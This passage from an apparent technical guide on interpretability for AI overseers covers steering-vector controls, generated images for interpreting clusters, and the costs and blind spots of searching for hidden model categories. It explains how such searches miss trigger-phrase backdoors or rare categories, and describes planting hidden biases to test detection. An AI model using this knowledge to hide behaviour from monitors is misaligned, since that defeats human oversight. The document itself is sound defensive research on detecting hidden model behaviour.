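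*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* shows why the choice of control matters. The researchers added vectors for categories of reasoning to a model without reasoning training, at points where a trained model would use those categories. In two model pairs, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the models. Random vectors made the model worse, but vectors for randomly chosen categories still closed 20% to 28% of the gap. Part of the benefit therefore came from adding any reasoning vector, whatever its category. A comparison with random vectors alone would not have shown this.

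*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that intervening along directions found without labels can amplify or suppress a model's reflection on its reasoning. Rosser raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, or lowered it to zero, by changing a model's weights along the atom for bulleted lists.

### Generated images as a picture of a cluster

A generator conditioned on cluster numbers can help an overseer guess what a cluster represents. It can produce any number of new examples, and details that vary among them are unlikely to define the cluster. The overseer can also keep the random noise fixed and change only the cluster number. The two resulting images may then differ mainly in what the generator has learned to vary with the cluster number.

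Such pairs could serve as input edits for a category that nobody can describe in words. However, watermarks and backgrounds that tend to appear with the category may change too, especially under strong guidance. If the generator has copied its training images, the new examples add nothing.

An overseer should therefore run the generated images through the network that supplied the clusters and check whether they fall in the intended cluster. Even if they do, the images only illustrate the cluster and don't show that either network uses the category for anything else.

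### What a search costs and what it can miss

Looking through clusters takes little work compared with testing them. At ten seconds per trial, the first round of 8,000 trials takes about 22 hours of people's time. Edits on the scale of the loan study need up to 5,000 model responses per category (2,500 applications in two versions each), or up to two million for 400 clusters. Arcuschin and colleagues cut their costs by about a third by stopping tests early when the result was already clear or had little chance of becoming clear.

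An overseer will want to screen out most clusters before running the more demanding tests, but a screen can remove useful ones. Rosser scored each atom by how similarly its training examples affected the weights, and 457 of the 500 scored below 0.1. Rosser tested only five atoms, all of which scored above 0.1. Of these, the atom for bulleted lists produced the largest increase in a behaviour, though it scored only 0.103. The tests don't show how many of the 457 lower-scoring atoms would also have increased a behaviour.

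Finding nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden group of errors. A method as good as Domino finds such a group 36% of the time, and we can generously assume that it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that there is a hidden group falls only to

(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) ≈ 39%

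Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give people a false sense of security.

A search can miss a category if the overseer clusters the wrong layer, if the category is a direction instead of a group, or if it is too rare to get its own cluster. A search can also miss a category that is absent from the inputs. For example, if a model behaves badly only when a certain phrase appears, clustering test prompts that lack the phrase cannot reveal the problem.

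Planting a category and checking that the search finds it makes a negative result stronger evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and their method detected 85% of these biases. If the same search then finds nothing in the unmodified model, a bias of similar strength and kind is less likely to be there. But the researchers had to think of each bias before they could plant it, so the 85% detection rate may not apply to categories that nobody has thought of.
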